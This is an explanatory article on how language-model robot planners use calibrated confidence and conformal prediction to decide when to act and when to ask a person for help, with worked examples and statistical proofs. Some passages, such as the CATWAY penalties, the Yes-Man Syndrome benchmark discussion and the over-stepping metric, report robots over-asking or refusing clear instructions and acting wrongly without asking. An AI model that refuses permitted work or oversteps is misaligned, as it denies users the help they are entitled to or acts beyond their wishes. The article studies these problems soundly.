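# Calibrated Uncertainty and Conformal Prediction for Deciding When Robots Should Ask Humans for Help

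## How a language-model robot decides, and when it should ask

A robot's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the robot is right. For example, about 80% of the actions it rates 80% likely to be right turn out right. Since 2022, engineers have built robots that take instructions in ordinary language and use a language model to choose each action. The model can choose a wrong action while rating it nearly certain to be right. With calibrated confidence, a robot could act alone when one action is clearly right and ask a person when several are plausible. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to set the threshold between acting and asking, offers a way to guarantee a success rate for that decision.

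### From an instruction to a movement

A language-model planner reads an instruction and a description of the scene, then selects the robot's next high-level action, such as "pick up the sponge". *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner of this kind, KnowNo, built at Princeton University and Google DeepMind. In the paper's opening example, a person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", but there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic. The robot then goes through five steps.

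1. An object detector turns the camera image into text: on the counter there is a metal bowl, a plastic bowl and a microwave.
2. The language model receives this text, the instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes. It writes four candidate actions, that is, possible next steps. One puts the plastic bowl in the microwave, another the metal bowl.
3. The software adds a fifth candidate, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five, labels them A to E and asks the model for the letter of the correct one. The probability that the model gives each letter is that action's confidence score.
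4. A decision rule discards the candidates with low scores. If exactly one remains, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise it asks the person.
5. A low-level controller converts the chosen sentence into motion.

For simple pick-and-place work, the controller needs little more than the object's position and the arm's geometry. In the kitchen, Ren and colleagues mostly used RT-1, a neural network that maps raw observations to movements. For harder tasks, including putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, they scripted the movements and assumed the objects' positions were known.

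This division of labour limits what a confidence score can cover. The planner in this design only reads text, so if the detector misses the metal bowl, the planner receives a description with one bowl and nothing to indicate that there is a choice. The score also covers only which action to take, and a robot can choose the right bowl and still drop it. Ren and colleagues say their guarantee assumes a complete description of the scene and a controller that carries out the chosen action correctly.

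### Four reasons to ask

Change the bowls on the counter and the robot needs to ask for quite different reasons.

Suppose both bowls are plastic. The instruction is now ambiguous, and the natural question is "Which bowl?", which only the person can answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division between uncertainty that more training data would reduce and uncertainty that it would not. Uncertainty about which of two equally suitable bowls the person means is of the second kind, but the person's answer removes it.

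When there is only one bowl and its material is unknown, the instruction is clear but the model lacks knowledge. The robot should ask a factual question, such as "Is this bowl safe to heat?" Unlike a preference, the answer can come from anyone who knows the bowl, and it will still hold next week. Robots should probably ask such questions sparingly. In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,000 ambiguous kitchen instructions by what it takes to resolve them: 42% depend on the person's preferences, 42.5% on common-sense knowledge and 15.5% on safety. They expect a good robot to ask about preferences every time, but not to ask whether it should wash the vegetables before making a salad; someone who wants them unwashed can say so.

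The bowl may also be too heavy for the arm. Asking "Which bowl?" is then useless, because the robot needs either physical help or permission to do something else. In one demonstration in *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022), a robot failed to lift a purple block that the experimenters had made too heavy. After a person pointed out the weight, the planner proposed finding a lighter block. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) uses physical help instead: a remote operator steps in where the robot has failed, and the planner continues from the result. In both cases the problem appeared only after the robot tried the task, so reading the instruction more carefully would not have prevented it.

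The last case is a counter with only the metal bowl on it. The instruction is clear and the arm can lift the bowl, but carrying out the order could start a fire. The robot should either ask whether to act at all, and say why, or refuse. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) assigns a penalty of 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, and 1 for a needless question. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 2, since a person who insists may get the robot to do it. These penalties reflect an operator's priorities, not measurements of harm. *CATWAY* also has the robot refuse impossible instructions outright, so researchers do not agree that inability is a reason to ask.

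The original scene, with one metal and one plastic bowl, mixes these cases because the words fit both bowls but only one is safe. Ren and colleagues have the robot ask which bowl the person means. Ivanova and colleagues have a nearly identical task, in which any microwave-safe plate will do for a portion of buffalo wings. They expect the robot to settle most such cases by itself, though they tolerate an obvious question more when safety is at stake. Which view is right depends on whether the planner reliably rules out metal. If it does, only one bowl is left and the robot has nothing to ask. Otherwise the robot should ask, but "Which bowl?" is a poor question because a distracted person may answer "the metal one".

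Confidence scores do not distinguish between these reasons. A model might give each bowl a score of 45% because the person could want either, or because it has no information about which is safe. To tell such cases apart, *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) first estimates whether a command is clear, then uses a further prompt about the robot's situation to sort the unclear commands into ambiguous and infeasible. It asks questions only about the ambiguous ones. The user's answer also has to be informative. The planner in *OntoPlan* (2026) reached the goal in 8 of 10 ambiguous tasks when users answered its questions, but in 1 of 10 when it received a fixed automatic reply.

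### One letter instead of a sentence

The detour through letters in step 3 may look odd, given that a language model already assigns a probability to any sentence. It does so token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a sentence $y$ made of tokens $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k$, the probability is a product:

$$p(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(\sigma_i \mid \sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{i-1})$$

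A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so longer sentences tend to score lower. If each token has probability 0.9, a sentence of five tokens scores 0.59 and one of ten tokens scores 0.35. "Put plastic bowl in microwave" would then score higher than "pick up the plastic bowl and put it in the microwave", though both describe the same action. The probability of an action is also split among all the ways of wording it, so none of them looks likely.

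Multiple choice deals with both problems. The model scores each candidate by a single token, its letter, so the candidate's length doesn't affect the score. The prompt also steers the model towards candidates that differ in meaning, which keeps paraphrases from competing. Without the fifth option, "an option not listed here", the model would have to divide all its probability among the other four actions even if all four were wrong, and the highest-scoring one could look convincing. If the fifth option is correct and survives the decision rule, the person supplies the missing action.

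In a simulated task with blocks and bowls on a table, Ren and colleagues compared letter scores with raw sentence probabilities and with sentence probabilities corrected for length by averaging over the tokens. All three methods had the same target success rate of 85%. The candidate sentences varied most in length when instructions were vague about number ("a few blocks"). In those cases the robot asked for help 79% of the time with letter scores and every time with either kind of sentence score. When instructions were vague about the names of objects, the sentences were of similar length, and the robot asked 18% of the time with letter scores, 32% with raw sentence scores and 36% with corrected ones. Correcting for length therefore did not reduce requests for help. Ren and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format also makes the model's confidence more accurate. The results fit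 that explanation, but the comparison used only one language model.

The letters used to label the options can also bias the model's choice. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, leaned towards D and E and away from A and B. A more basic problem is that many proprietary models no longer expose token probabilities, as Derner points out. One substitute is to ask the model the same question ten times and count the votes. Derner tried this on three small models, each with and without a short reasoning step. All ten answers agreed on 74% to 98% of the instructions, depending on the configuration, and such frequent agreement gives the decision rule very little information. The model can also state its confidence as a number, but Lin and colleagues, who followed four models through tasks of up to 50 steps, found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

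### What calibration adds

All these methods produce raw scores, which may not match how often the action is right. Scores are calibrated if, among all decisions with a score of $p$, a share $p$ are correct. The table shows invented numbers for three imaginary planners.

| Confidence score | Calibrated planner: right in 100 decisions | Overconfident planner | Underconfident planner |
|---|---|---|---|
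| 60% | 60 | 45 | 80 |
| 80% | 80 | 60 | 90 |
| 95% | 95 | 70 | 99 |

Expected calibration error is a common summary of the mismatch. It groups decisions into bins by score, then averages the gap between mean score and actual success rate across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of decisions. The overconfident planner has gaps of 15, 20 and 25 points, so its error is 20 points if the three scores are equally common.

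Suppose all three planners act alone when their score is 80% or above and ask otherwise, and that the scores are again equally common. When acting alone, the calibrated planner is right 87.5% of the time and the overconfident one 65%. The underconfident planner asks for help with decisions it scores at 60%, even though it would get 80% of them right, enough to meet the threshold. An 80% threshold therefore does not by itself guarantee any rate of success. It applies to the model's scores, and only evidence of how those scores relate to success can show how often the robot will be right in the kitchen.

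A perfectly calibrated planner can still be unable to choose, for example when it gives each of two bowls 50% in scenes where each is right half the time. The right threshold for acting also depends on the consequences of a mistake. Suppose an instruction is either clear, with probability $p$, or unsafe. Under Derner's penalties, acting has an expected penalty of $20(1-p)$ and asking has one of $p + 2(1-p)$, so acting has the lower penalty only when $p$ exceeds 18/19, about 95%. If the instruction is either clear or merely ambiguous, the threshold is 5/6, about 83%. Both thresholds require $p$ to be calibrated. Conformal prediction avoids that requirement by leaving the scores unchanged and using labelled examples to choose the threshold.

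### Earlier robots: SayCan and Inner Monologue

The language-model planners that came before KnowNo had no such threshold. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, a planner built at Google and its sister company Everyday Robots. For every skill the robot had, SayCan multiplied the language model's probability that the skill was a useful next step by a learned estimate of the chance that the robot could complete it from where it stood. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product, added it to the plan and repeated the calculation until the model chose "done". On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan picked a correct plan 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. Without the estimate of whether the robot could complete each skill, correct plans fell to 67%.

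That second number measures only what the robot can do, so it doesn't cover the other reasons to ask for help. If the arm can lift both bowls equally well, the choice depends only on the language score, and the robot takes the same action whether the split is 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. It could not stop and ask at any point. Ahn and colleagues report trouble with ambiguous references.

Inner Monologue, from many of the same researchers, fed text back into the prompt as the robot worked, reporting whether the last action had succeeded, which objects were in view, and what a person had said. With a few examples in the prompt and no further training, the planner could also ask a person questions. In 120 trials in a real kitchen, some of which people deliberately disturbed, success rose from SayCan's 30.8% to 60.4%. The gain came from the reports on success and objects, not from asking questions, which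 was a separate case study.

Prompting is the simplest way to make a robot ask, and it has a strong effect. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six models 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out, each paired with a photograph. The best model held back on 39.0% of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, Google's model for robot planning, on 16.5%. When several objects fitted the description, such as two plastic bowls, the six models together held back 2.6% of the time. Adding a written policy and some examples to the prompt raised the Gemini model's rate from 18.2% to 93.6% on a subset of 1,000 instructions. But the test includes no instructions that a robot should simply carry out, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. The results therefore don't show how much of the gain comes from over-asking, which is requesting help even when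 an instruction is clear.

A designer can adjust the prompt until the balance between acting and asking looks about right. But neither SayCan nor Inner Monologue let the user specify a success rate, say 95% instead of 80%, and accept more questions in return.

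## The statistical guarantee for a single decision

Conformal prediction lets the user choose the success rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the method to work by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and others in the late 1990s. It can be used without knowing how a model arrives at its scores, so it suits language models as well as the simpler classifiers of that time. KnowNo uses split conformal prediction, a variant that needs little computation. It requires only the planner and a calibration set of example scenarios in which a person has marked the correct candidate action. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks.

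### Setting the threshold

The user picks an error level $\varepsilon$, such as 0.1 for a target of 90%. With $N$ calibration scenarios, the rest takes three steps.

1. For each scenario $i$, take the model's confidence in the correct action, $f(x_i)_{y_i}$, and subtract it from 1. The result is the nonconformity score $\kappa_i$, which is high when the model gave the correct action little confidence.
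2. Sort the scores and let $q$ be the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$. The brackets mean rounding up.
3. In a new scenario, keep every candidate whose confidence is at least $1-q$. The candidates that remain form the prediction set.

Suppose 19 calibration scenarios have these invented scores, from smallest to largest: 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22, 0.26, 0.30, 0.35, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.88. For a 90% target, $k$ is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest score is 0.70, so the robot keeps every candidate with a confidence of 0.30 or more. Someone then asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the planner produces these confidence scores, which are also invented.

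| Candidate action | Confidence | In the prediction set? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.41 | Yes |
| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.06 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.03 | No |
| Put the metal bowl next to the microwave | 0.02 | No |

Two candidates remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the first score had risen to 0.93, no other candidate could have reached 0.30, and the robot would have acted without asking.

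A threshold of 30% is less risky than it may look, because it is used to rule candidates out. The robot acts alone only when all candidates but one fall below it. In a worked example in *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024), $q$ is 0.85, so even a second candidate with a confidence of 15% is enough to make the robot ask.

### Why the threshold works

The new scenario also has a correct action, unknown to the robot, with nonconformity score $\kappa_{N+1}$. The prediction set contains the correct action exactly when $\kappa_{N+1} \le q$, so the proof only has to show how often a new score exceeds the $k$-th smallest of $N$ old ones.

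This takes one assumption, exchangeability: shuffling the $N+1$ scenarios would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same source satisfy it. Under exchangeability, the new scenario differs from the old ones only in having come last. If no two scores are equal, the new score is therefore equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ places when all the scores are sorted. It lies below $q$ exactly when it takes one of the first $k$ places, because then at most $k-1$ of the old scores are smaller. Writing $C(x)$ for the prediction set and $y$ for the correct action, this gives

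$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) = \frac{k}{N+1} = \frac{\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil}{N+1} \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

This probability is called the coverage. In the example, the new score has 20 possible places, and the set includes the correct action if the score falls in one of the first 18, so coverage is exactly 90%. Without ties, coverage can exceed the target by at most $1/(N+1)$.

The "+1" accounts for the new scenario, and leaving it out can push coverage well below the target when there are few examples. With 20 examples, omitting it would select the 18th smallest score, because 18 is 90% of 20, and coverage would be 18/21, or 86%. Including it selects the 19th score, which raises coverage to 19/21, or 90.5%. With eight examples or fewer, the formula gives a rank larger than the number of scores. The convention is then to set $q$ to infinity, which keeps every candidate and makes the robot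 ask every time.

Ties can only raise coverage, sometimes by a lot. Suppose a planner derives its confidence from ten votes, and in 95% of scenarios all ten go to the correct action. Then $q$ will usually be 0 whether the user sets a target of 80% or 90%, and coverage will be about 95% either way. The guarantee holds, but the user can no longer control the success rate by changing the target.

The proof does not depend on the planner's quality. A bad planner gives low confidence to correct actions, which raises $q$ and enlarges the prediction sets. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which is biased towards certain letters. On kitchen instructions with an 85% target, the robot's plans were right 87% of the time with either model, but it asked for help in 86% of cases with GPT-3.5, compared with 67% with PaLM 2.

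The proof does require a scoring procedure that treats the calibration scenarios and the new one alike. An engineer who tries two prompts and keeps the one that does better on the calibration set violates this requirement, because that prompt may suit those particular scenarios. Angelopoulos and colleagues include a version of this mistake as an exercise. Choosing the prompt on a separate set of examples avoids the problem.

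### The luck of one calibration set

The 90% in the example is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the scenario the robot meets afterwards. In practice, engineers calibrate a robot once and may use the same $q$ for months. If the 19 calibration examples happened to be easy, $q$ is too small and the robot drops correct actions too often for as long as it uses that threshold.

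Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out how far coverage can stray. His result needs slightly more than exchangeability, namely that the scenarios are independent draws from one distribution. For a particular calibration set, let $c$ be the coverage over an endless run of new scenarios, which is the share of them whose score is at most $q$. Only the order of the scores matters, so one can treat them as $N$ random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that case $c$ is simply the $k$-th smallest of these numbers, and it follows a Beta distribution:

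$$c \sim \mathrm{Beta}(N+1-v,\; v), \qquad v = \lfloor (N+1)\varepsilon \rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With 19 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the coverage distribution is Beta(18, 2). Its mean is 90%, as the proof requires, but 42% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and 8% give less than 80%.

The remedy is to calibrate at a stricter error level $\hat\varepsilon$ than the one the user asked for. The engineer chooses a small probability $\delta$ of drawing an unlucky calibration set, then looks for the largest $\hat\varepsilon$ that satisfies

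$$\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}_{N+1-v,\,v}(\delta) \ge 1-\varepsilon, \qquad v = \lfloor (N+1)\hat\varepsilon \rfloor$$

The left-hand side is the coverage that all but a share $\delta$ of calibration sets exceed. Ren and colleagues used $N = 400$ and $\delta = 0.01$, usually with a target coverage of 85%. Calibrating at $\hat\varepsilon = 0.15$ gives $v = 60$, and nearly half of all calibration sets would then give coverage below the target. At $v = 45$, 1.3% still do. At $v = 44$ the share drops to 0.8%, which is within the 1% limit, so $\hat\varepsilon$ has to be 44/401, or about 0.11. The robot then uses the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st, which raises its average coverage from 85% to 89%. The extra four points protect against an unlucky calibration set, but the robot asks more questions.

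The more examples there are, the less the error level has to be lowered. An error level of 0.13 would be enough with 2,000 examples, but it would have to be 0.06 with 80. Vovk also gives a formula that doesn't need the Beta distribution, $\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon - \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2N}$. This formula is cruder and gives 0.074 for KnowNo's numbers, so the robot would ask for help more often than necessary.

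Even with this adjustment, 85% is still a long-run rate. If the true rate is 85%, the observed rate in 200 trials will typically be about 2.5 points higher or lower by chance.

### From coverage to a finished task

In their Proposition 1, Ren and colleagues connect the coverage of prediction sets to what the user wants, which is a completed task such as heating the bowl. If the robot asks for help whenever the prediction set does not contain exactly one action, then with probability $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration set, it completes at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of new tasks.

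The proof has three cases. If the prediction set contains only the correct action, the robot carries it out. If the set also contains other actions, the robot asks and the person picks the correct one. The robot can fail only if the correct action is missing from the set. It then either does the wrong thing or offers the person only wrong options, and the person stops the robot. Calibration limits how often the correct action is missing, and hence how often the robot fails. If the planner hasn't generated the correct action, "an option not listed here" counts as the correct one.

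The success rate therefore measures how well the robot and the person perform together. A robot that kept all five candidates every time would meet any target, because it would ask for help with every decision.

The guarantee of task success depends on three assumptions. First, new scenarios must come from the same source as the calibration scenarios, so a robot calibrated on kitchen instructions has no guarantee in a workshop. Second, perception and execution must be free of errors. In the kitchen trials, 87% of plans were right, but the robot completed only 76% of tasks because the low-level controller succeeded about 86% of the time. Third, the person must answer truthfully and correctly, as Ren and colleagues assumed in their experiments. If a robot asks in 67% of scenarios and people choose wrongly 5% of the time, mistaken answers alone can lower the success rate by about three percentage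 points.

The basic version also assumes that each scenario has a single correct action. Ren and colleagues drop this assumption elsewhere in the paper and extend the guarantee to tasks with several steps.

### What an average can hide

A user who hears "85% success" may take it to mean that the robot is right 85% of the time when it acts without asking. The guarantee does not imply this. It averages over all scenarios, including those in which the robot asks, and a set with several candidates may contain the right one more often than a set with one. The error level gives only a weak bound on the decisions the robot makes alone:

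$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{acts alone}) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{P(\text{acts alone})}$$

With an 85% target and a help rate of 67%, the robot acts alone in a third of scenarios, and up to 45% of those decisions could be wrong without violating the guarantee. At a help rate of 90%, all of the decisions it makes alone could be wrong. The calibration procedure does not rule out this worst case, in which every set with more than one action contains the correct one.

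Coverage varies with set size in practice. In *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025) grouped an image classifier's prediction sets by size. Using the same nonconformity score as KnowNo and a 95% target, they found that coverage in the worst group was about 20 points below target. For robots, the relevant measure is how often they over-step, meaning they act without asking and are wrong. Liang and colleagues report over-stepping as a share of the decisions in which the robot was certain, because it can't be determined from the success rate or the help rate.

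A low average error rate can also hide a high error rate in one group. Vovk's example is a predictor with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and no women. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) describes two overlapping classes, one of which makes up 95% of all cases. Choosing the likelier class every time is correct for 96% of cases overall, but only 32% of those in the rare class. A household robot could have the same problem if most of its instructions were about tidying and a few were about the stove, because failures on the stove would hardly affect the average.

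One solution is to calibrate each group separately. Vovk shows that this gives every group its own guarantee. The engineer has to define the groups in advance and find enough examples for each. If Ren and colleagues had split their 400 examples into five groups of 80, each group would have needed the error level of 0.06, and the robot would probably have asked for help more often. Labelling 400 examples for each group instead would have taken about seven and a half hours in total.

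A guarantee for every individual scenario is useless without further assumptions. Vovk proves that when scenarios never repeat exactly, any method with such a guarantee must include each possible answer, however implausible, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. At an 85% target, a robot with five candidates would have to keep at least 4.25 of them on average.

Coverage also concerns the action the user intends, which may be unsafe. Liang and colleagues calibrate as KnowNo does and count a success when the prediction set includes what the user meant. In the scene with two bowls, a set containing both counts as a success because it includes the plastic bowl, even though the robot is also offering to microwave the metal one. Their test instructions also include a direct order to put a metal bowl in the microwave. If the calibration labels follow the user's wishes in such cases, higher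 coverage makes the robot more likely to keep the dangerous action in the set. Liang and colleagues therefore separately measure how often prediction sets contain an unsafe option and how often the robot is certain of an unsafe action. Limiting unsafe actions requires a different kind of calibration that targets safety.

### Few options or few questions

Ren and colleagues also want the robot to ask as little as possible, so they rely on a theorem by Sadinle and colleagues. If the model's scores equal the true probabilities that each action is correct, then keeping every candidate above a common threshold gives the smallest average prediction set of any rule with the same coverage. Each candidate the robot keeps adds one to the size of the set and adds its probability of being correct to the coverage. The robot therefore needs the fewest candidates if it takes the most probable ones first,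 across all scenarios, and stops when it reaches the target coverage.

This condition is hard to meet. Ren and colleagues suggest that large language models' scores may come close to true probabilities, but GPT-3.5's letter bias shows that some models' scores do not. Wrong scores invalidate the claim about size but not the coverage guarantee.

Average set size is also a poor measure of how much a robot bothers people, because a question with two options interrupts someone as much as a question with four. Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016), in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*, give an example in which the rule with the smallest average set size leads to the most questions. Three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the target is 80%. The rule with the smallest average size always keeps the top two. Another rule keeps only the top answer 40% of the time,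 at random, and all three otherwise. The table applies both rules to a robot that asks whenever more than one candidate remains.

| | Always keep the top two | Keep one or all three |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 80% | 80% |
| Average set size | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Robot asks | 100% | 60% |
| Person finds no right option and stops the robot | 20% | 0% |
| Robot acts alone and is wrong | 0% | 20% |

The second rule saves 40 questions in every 100, but both rules fail in 20% of cases. Under the first rule, a person always intervenes before anything happens, but every failure under the second is a wrong action by the robot. Proposition 1 counts both kinds of failure equally. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong action does, so a designer who minimises questions subject only to a coverage constraint may end up with a more dangerous robot.

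Ren and colleagues name fewer interruptions as a goal for future work, and Wang and colleagues have since built a nonconformity score to achieve this. They derive the score from an objective that penalises any set with more than one option and adds a smaller penalty for each option in the set. They tested it with a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four possible answers. At 95% coverage, the share of sets with several options fell from 67.5% with KnowNo's score to 58.7%, while the average set size rose only from 2.43 to 2.48. Dropping the penalty for each option lowered the share further, to 54.4%, but then every set contained either one answer or all four. A robot using this last version would ask fewer questions, but it would not have ruled out any of the options when it asked.

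### When no candidate is left

A prediction set can also be empty. Suppose the calibration scores had been lower and $q$ were 0.40. The robot would keep only candidates with a confidence of 0.60 or more, and neither bowl in the microwave scene reaches that. KnowNo still asks for help, but the robot has no options to offer, and under Proposition 1 the person stops it. The guarantee counts this as a failure, although a real robot could ask an open question.

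An empty set can be a useful warning that a scenario is unlike anything in the calibration set. It can also mean that the user set the target too low. Suppose a planner's first choice is right 95% of the time and the user calibrates for 85%. Without ties, coverage will be close to 85%, so the threshold removes a correct first choice in at least about 10% of scenarios. Every other candidate has a lower score, so the set is empty and the robot stops even though it would have been right. At a fixed target, this happens more often as the planner improves.

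Empty sets occurred in at most about 0.1% of cases in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but their target was 95%. Ren and colleagues used targets of 75% and 85%, which an accurate planner has more room to exceed.

Sadinle and colleagues propose two ways to avoid empty sets. The first is to fill each one with the model's top choice. This suits a classifier that has to answer, but it would make a robot act without asking in the scenarios where even its best option scored below the threshold. The second is to cap the threshold at $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of candidates. The confidence scores add up to 1, so at least one of them must reach $1/K$, and no set can be empty. With five candidates the cap is 0.20. In the microwave scene both bowls would return to the set, and the robot would again ask which one the person means. Lowering the threshold never reduces coverage, but it does add options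 to other sets, which leads to more questions. For an accurate planner, a simpler fix is to raise the coverage target, and Sadinle and colleagues observe that empty sets may show there is room to do so. Raising the target from 85% to 95% would lower the threshold and turn many of the empty sets into single correct actions.

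## Guarantees for long tasks, several valid actions, robot teams and unsafe acts

Clearing a table might take a robot ten decisions in a row. If each has 85% coverage and the errors are independent, all ten prediction sets contain the correct action only $0.85^{10}$ of the time, or about 20%. Whether or not errors are independent, the chance that at least one step goes wrong is at most the sum of the chances for the separate steps, known as the union bound. To keep this sum at 15%, each of the ten steps needs 98.5% coverage.

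With 400 calibration examples and a 1% allowance for an unlucky calibration set, such a strict target would require $q$ to be the largest of the 400 scores, so one mislabelled example could set the threshold for every decision. The union bound is also stricter than necessary when errors cluster. If the same 15% of tasks went wrong at every step and the rest never did, 85% coverage per step would be enough.

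A more basic problem is that the steps of a task are not independent draws from one distribution, because what the robot sees at step four depends on what it did at step three. The single-step proof therefore does not apply to them.

### One score for a whole task

Ren and colleagues get around this by treating a whole task as one calibration example. A person labels the correct action at every step, with each new step following from correct actions at the earlier ones. The nonconformity score comes from the step at which the model gave the correct action the least confidence:

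$$\kappa_i = 1 - \min_t f(x_i^t)_{y_i^t}$$

If the correct actions in a three-step task have confidences of 0.92, 0.41 and 0.78, the task's score is 1 minus the lowest confidence, or 1 − 0.41 = 0.59. The engineer picks $q$ from these scores as before, and the robot applies the same threshold at every step. Labelling 400 such sequences took about four hours.

The proof rests on a simple fact: the smallest of several numbers is above a threshold exactly when all of them are.

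$$\min_t f(x^t)_{y^t} \ge 1-q \iff f(x^t)_{y^t} \ge 1-q \text{ for every } t \iff y^t \in C(x^t) \text{ for every } t$$

The whole correct plan passes the calibrated threshold with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, because whole tasks can be exchangeable even though their steps are not. When it does, every set the robot builds along the way contains the correct action. The robot can therefore build its sets one at a time, without knowing what later steps will look like, and still have the guarantee for the whole task.

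The calibration sequences contain only correct past actions, whereas a robot in use can make mistakes. The guarantee still holds if the person always answers correctly. When the correct plan passes the threshold, the first set contains the correct action, and either the robot takes it or the person picks it. The second step then follows a correct action, just as in calibration, and so on to the end. Given correct answers, the robot can take a wrong action only if a set omits the correct one, and the guarantee already counts that task as a failure. The calibration doesn't account for wrong answers from the person.

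The robot still asks more questions on longer tasks. Each extra step is another chance for low confidence, so $q$ rises and the robot keeps more candidates at every step. If the steps of a ten-step task are independent, 85% for the task requires 98.4% per step, which is barely less strict than the union bound. The method helps more when errors cluster, because the calibration scores reflect the clustering without anyone having to model it. The threshold is also steadier, since it is the 357th of 400 scores instead of the largest.

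The guarantee is an average over tasks, so it can hide a lower success rate on long tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have one step, half have ten, and every step has the same independent chance of error. A robot calibrated to 85% overall would then succeed in about 97% of the short tasks and 73% of the long ones. Calibrating each length separately would fix this. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a method for fine-tuning robot planners, still uses one threshold for every step and relies on Ren and colleagues' proof.

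### Several valid actions

So far each step has had one correct action, but there are two if someone asks for a soda and would be happy with either the Coke or the Sprite on the table. In such cases, Ren and colleagues require the prediction set to contain at least one valid action. In calibration, they score each scenario by the valid action with the highest confidence. If the Coke gets 0.60 and the Sprite 0.25, the nonconformity score is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The same rule picks the label in every scenario, so the scenarios remain exchangeable and the proof still holds.

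In longer tasks the valid plans form a tree. For example, a robot that has to pick up three blocks in any order has six valid plans. Calibration follows a single branch, taking the valid action with the highest confidence at each step, and the guarantee holds only if the robot stays on that branch. When the robot asks for help, the person therefore has to choose the highest-ranked valid option, even if they prefer another. Ren and colleagues list the options in order of confidence and ask people to choose the first valid one.

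The alternative is to require that the set contain all the valid actions. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, do this in a system that chooses among sampled robot movements. They score a scenario by the valid action with the lowest confidence, which raises the soda example's score from 0.40 to 0.75. Higher scores raise $q$, so the set also includes more wrong options. When a scenario has several valid actions, a set that contains them all has at least two members, so the robot asks. If 40% of scenarios have several valid actions and the target is 85%, the robot has to ask in at least 25% of all scenarios, however good its model is.

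Yuan and colleagues accept this because they don't want the robot to guess a preference the user hasn't stated. I think the disagreement is mostly about what the labels mean.

If two actions are "valid" because the person would be happy with either of two drinks, asking wastes their time, and the prediction set needs to contain only one of the actions. If "valid" means that the person could have meant either of two bowls, the robot needs to ask. The set should then contain both bowls, because with only one the robot would guess instead of asking.

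Liang and colleagues tried another way to cover every valid option. For each possible combination of options, they asked the model whether that combination was exactly the set of valid ones. Five options have 31 non-empty combinations. The resulting prediction sets were usually too large, and calibrating on a single correct answer worked better.

### Teams of robots

The number of options at each step grows exponentially with the number of robots. Suppose each robot can do 28 things, such as going to the fridge or grabbing the apple. A central planner that treats the team as one large robot has to choose among 28² = 784 joint actions for two robots, 21,952 for three and about 5 × 10²¹ for fifteen. Conformal prediction needs a confidence score for every option, so the computation soon becomes impractical.

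*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) introduces S-ATLAS, a planner that avoids the joint choice by having the robots choose in turn. The first robot's language model reads the mission and scores that robot's 28 options. The second robot's model reads the same text plus the first robot's choice, and so on through the team. Fifteen robots need 15 × 28 = 420 scores per time step. Each robot has its own prediction set, so the person can see which robot needs help.

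S-ATLAS treats a mission with $H$ time steps and $N$ robots as a sequence of $H \times N$ decisions. It scores the whole sequence by the least confident correct decision, and KnowNo's proof still applies. In simulated household missions with one to fifteen robots, using GPT-3.5, 94.6% of plans were correct at a 90% target and 96.6% at a 95% target. The robots asked a person for help with 4.4% of decisions at the lower target and 8.1% at the higher one. These figures cover planning only, because S-ATLAS assumes a known environment and flawless execution.

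The central planner was practical to run only with two robots and small language models. The two approaches compared as follows over 20 test missions.

| | S-ATLAS, Llama 2 7B | Central planner, Llama 2 7B | S-ATLAS, Llama 3 8B | Central planner, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to design a plan | 3 | 23 | 4 | 24 |
| Help rate at 80% target | 16% | 62% | 1.4% | 13.4% |
| Help rate at 90% target | 29% | 88% | 8% | 30% |

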